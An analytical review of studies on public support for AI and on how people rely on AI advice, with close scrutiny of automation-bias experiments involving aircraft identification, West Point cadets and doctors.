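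These distinctions are sensible, but they were drawn after the result was known, and they limit the theory to the one case where it seemed to work. A fairer test would use another routine task that people can either do themselves or hand to someone else. Researchers could ask, for instance, whether people who pay an accountant are more willing to let software file their taxes than people who fill in the forms themselves.

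### Is there any evidence of "contempt"?

*Adopting AI: How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, the study of the public, also states in its abstract that people are less likely to support AI in their own lives, especially when it automates tasks they are used to performing. The evidence for this is weak. Drivers were not significantly more hostile to self-driving cars than non-drivers, and the use of AI in surgery, which hardly anyone performs, was not more popular than self-driving cars.

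On average, respondents support self-driving cars more readily than they would ride in them. But Horowitz and colleagues do not show that this gap is wider among experienced drivers or AI users, and people who have never used AI can also be nervous about riding in a driverless car.

The results by state are mixed. In both studies, support for self-driving cars was lower in the states that make the most cars, but fear for jobs could explain this as well as familiarity could. In the states with the most healthcare employment, however, members of the public were more favourable to autonomous surgery. The result that comes closest to suggesting that familiarity makes people less favourable to AI is the quiz result on weapons, which the paper does not discuss.

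### Later research on knowledge and trust

Two quiz questions measure knowledge only roughly. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used tests of 17 or 25 questions and found that people with lower scores were usually keener on AI. Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers were more willing to use a chatbot for their written assignments. The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,006 people, selected to represent the US population, who chose between AI and a human for five tasks.

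Another of their studies raises a problem for the AI index, which combines use and knowledge. Among 401 online workers, each additional correct answer on a 17-point knowledge test was associated with 0.09 points less use of AI over the previous six months, on a five-point scale. If heavy users tend to know less, a heavy user who knows little about AI and a light user who knows a lot may get the same index score. Careless answers may account for some of this association, because someone who clicks at random will get a low test score and report middling use of tools that a careful respondent has never used.

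Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny, and that this awe makes them want to use it. They were more willing to use it even though, in one of the studies, they thought it less capable and feared it more. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more receptive. Driving and surgery could be seen as either kind of task. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, cautions that promoting AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it.

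*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes a spring 2024 experiment that appears to test familiarity directly. In it, 1,491 Americans read short news extracts on language, medicine and dating. A random half read about AI, including chatbot companions, and the rest read about science without AI, such as how babies learn language. Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary) for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

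This does not show that learning about AI reduces trust in it. Nobody measured trust before the reading, and the comparison group read about something else, so the people who read about AI may have ended up trusting it more than before. The extracts also differed in other ways. One described a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner, which some people find unsettling, while its matching extract described research on hormones and love.

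The gap in trust did not depend on how much people said they knew about AI or science. If knowing about AI made people trust it, the gap should have been smaller among people who said they knew more. However, only 23 respondents called themselves experts. In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that better communication about AI could build trust, but their experiment did not test this.

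Experience still seems to matter. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries, which found that experience with technology was among the most consistent predictors of trust in AI. They also report that people with greater AI competence say they trust AI more. Together with the results from Tully and colleagues, this suggests that being at ease with AI is rather different from being able to pass a test on it.

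In 2020, 65% of the public scored 0 or 1 on the index. AI has since become a common tool at work, but widespread use has not brought general approval. Attitudes still varied widely among the public employees in the survey that ICMA describes.

The spread of AI at work could make the familiarity hypothesis easier to test. In 2020 many users had probably chosen to use AI, whereas employees may now use it because their office bought it. If offices received a new tool in random order, researchers could survey staff before and after it arrived to see whether using it changes their views of AI.

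## Does experience with AI help people judge when to follow its advice?

An employee who welcomes a new AI tool may still follow its advice when it is wrong. Reliance differs from support because it is what people do with each piece of advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also distinguish reliance from trust, because people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. Under the definition they adopt, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

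Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the operators usually left the automated settings in place. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement when the advice should be followed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

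### One round of the experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how people handle advice from AI. Its 2022 survey covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Chinese and Russian samples represented only urban adults.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to its wings, wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. The last five were harder, and some of their images hid one of the three features completely.

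Suppose a respondent answers "friendly". The respondent then sees a message that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy. The message describes the algorithm either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The respondent can keep the first answer or switch. In other rounds the advice comes from a human analyst, described in the same two ways, and in about one round in nine the respondent gets no advice and no chance to switch.

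The study randomly assigned the source of the advice, how the message described that source, and whether the advice was right. An algorithm described as well tested was therefore wrong about as often as one described as still in testing, though respondents had no way of knowing this.

### Testing, trust and skill

Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and the effect for human analysts was almost the same. A well-tested human persuaded the most people, but when the adviser was still in testing, respondents switched more often for the algorithm than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a human trainee.

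The algorithm's description mattered mainly to respondents whose trust in AI was above average. Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that people who trust AI more are more likely to follow it, but their regressions don't support this. The coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative in all four models, so unless higher scores mean colder attitudes, respondents with warmer attitudes switched slightly less than otherwise similar people.

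Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched in just over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, because respondents had seen their results. The score also measures skill, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need advice less.

### A curve with an uncertain end

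Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall with AI background, a score that combines exposure to AI, experience of using it and knowledge of it. People with no background would be averse to algorithms. People with a little would rely on them too much, because they would know enough to feel they understood AI but not enough to see its limits. People with a lot would strike a balance. The researchers call this pattern a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their knowledge of it.

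The table gives the switching rates that their models predict for rounds with AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Exposure, such as hearing about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience of programming and AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |

The bend in the overall curve is statistically significant, but the upper end of the curve is based on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, and together they would have received AI advice in only about 110 rounds. Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge a weight of one-fifth in the overall score because the quiz was so hard.

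The 16% for the highest overall background also appears to be an extrapolation. The published coefficients give that figure for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the same equation predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

It is also unclear where reliance peaks. The peak is near the mean experience score of 0.22 in the raw averages, but at about 0.42 in the regression. Three-quarters of respondents scored below roughly 0.31, so if the regression is right, more experience with AI goes with more switching for most people.

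The experiment also did not test the Dunning-Kruger explanation directly, because it did not measure how well respondents thought they understood AI. Overconfidence can also have the opposite effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who overestimated their own skill at a task relied on AI too little. Overestimating your skill at a task is different from overestimating your understanding of AI, so both effects could exist. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that people's misjudgements of themselves when using AI don't all go in the same direction.

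### Is less switching better judgement?

Someone who never switches answers shows no automation bias but also misses every useful correction. A fall in switching from 25% to 16% is an improvement only if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

The switching rate can be a poor measure of how well people judge advice. In the practice rounds, respondents identified 2.65 aircraft out of 5 on average, or 53%, which is barely better than guessing. If someone equally accurate in the real rounds followed all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, their first answer would be wrong 47% of the time and the advice would be right in half of those cases, so they would switch in about 23% of rounds. Someone who tossed a coin whenever the advice contradicted them would switch in 25% of rounds. Perfect judgement and random choice would therefore produce almost the same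 switching rate, and both rates are close to the actual average.

Raees and Papangelis raise the same objection to switching rates in general, and they excluded from their review any study that measured reliance only in such ways. A better method is to compare accuracy before and after the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their 135 participants had to remember whether a briefly shown target was an enemy or a civilian, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

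Horowitz and Kahn report one result that accounts for whether the advice was right. Among respondents who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is the study's best evidence that experience improves judgement, although probably few respondents had both poor practice scores and a strong AI background.

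This relationship is still an association, because the experiment randomly assigned the advice people saw but not their knowledge of AI. For example, people who follow AI news or write code may also be more careful readers.

### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets in a required international relations course. They invited 529, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

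This time the researchers sorted the answers by whether the advice was right. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the aircraft against the guide. Here is an example of each category for a friendly aircraft.

| Category | First answer | AI advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Friendly | Enemy | Enemy |
| Correct reject | Friendly | Enemy | Friendly |
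| Algorithm aversion | Enemy | Friendly | Enemy |
| Correct use | Enemy | Friendly | Friendly |

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and automation bias was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' model predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 cases, but the difference between the groups remains statistically significant after accounting for each person answering several rounds.

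The cadets' real advantage may be larger, because their first answers were probably right more often, which gave them more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

The results for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so these figures imply that both groups rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe of cadets who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and must often have agreed with correct advice from the start.

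The researchers probably counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the advice "friendly" and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the study can't show whether cadets are more or less averse than other people.

The data also don't show why people followed wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence against the advice, from strong bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the advice anyway. A respondent who never looked at the guide and one who checked it but deferred to the algorithm would both count as biased. A reminder to check the guide would help only the first, because the second already checked it and needs a reason to trust what it shows.

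### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting, decision-making and AI probably helps cadets use AI appropriately, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Cadets scored an average of 0.41 on AI background, compared with 0.25 in the comparison group, and the researchers place them further along the curve towards good judgement.

The cadets' response to the descriptions of the advisers best supports this reading. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Good training should teach people to pay attention to evidence of reliability. The cadets' response could also mean that they read the messages more carefully, perhaps because the invitation came from the director of their course.

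However, AI background did not predict automation bias once the regression included whether someone was a cadet. If familiarity with AI protected the cadets, people with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often. The regression tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve. But the 2022 curve doesn't support the researchers' explanation either, because its peak, at about 0.42, almost matches the cadets' average score. This comparison is approximate because the two studies weight the parts of the score differently.

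The cadets were also much better at the task. The comparison group identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, and someone who is guessing has little reason to trust their own answer over a well-tested algorithm's, so following its advice is hardly a bias. The groups still differ after controlling for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the control may have removed only part of skill's influence.

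*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience in reading mammograms, rather than experience with AI, partly protected them from being misled.

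The three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared, also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues defend it because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The point about aircraft is sound, but it concerns people's ability to do the task, not their readiness to accept advice. By 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. The claim that training is the most important difference assumes what the comparison is supposed to show.

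The groups also differ in nationality, since the cadets attend an American academy and the comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not control for country. Repeating the survey with American students in 2025 would have dealt with both problems.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Related work suggests cadets can be quite open to a machine's influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half changed their answer when the adviser, whether robot or human, recommended minimising total deaths. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again when given the opposite advice. The dilemma had no correct answer,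 so this is evidence of persuasion rather than automation bias.

AI's errors can still mislead people who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed fictitious patients. They could all consult ChatGPT, but a random half received suggestions containing deliberate errors. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

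Studies of short lessons test the effect of training more directly. *Knowing About Knowing* cites one in which machine-learning tutorials reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but made no difference to the others. In another, people who were briefly taught that a model might perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of data relied on it less in those cases. Teaching people where a particular system fails may therefore be more useful than giving them more experience with AI in general.
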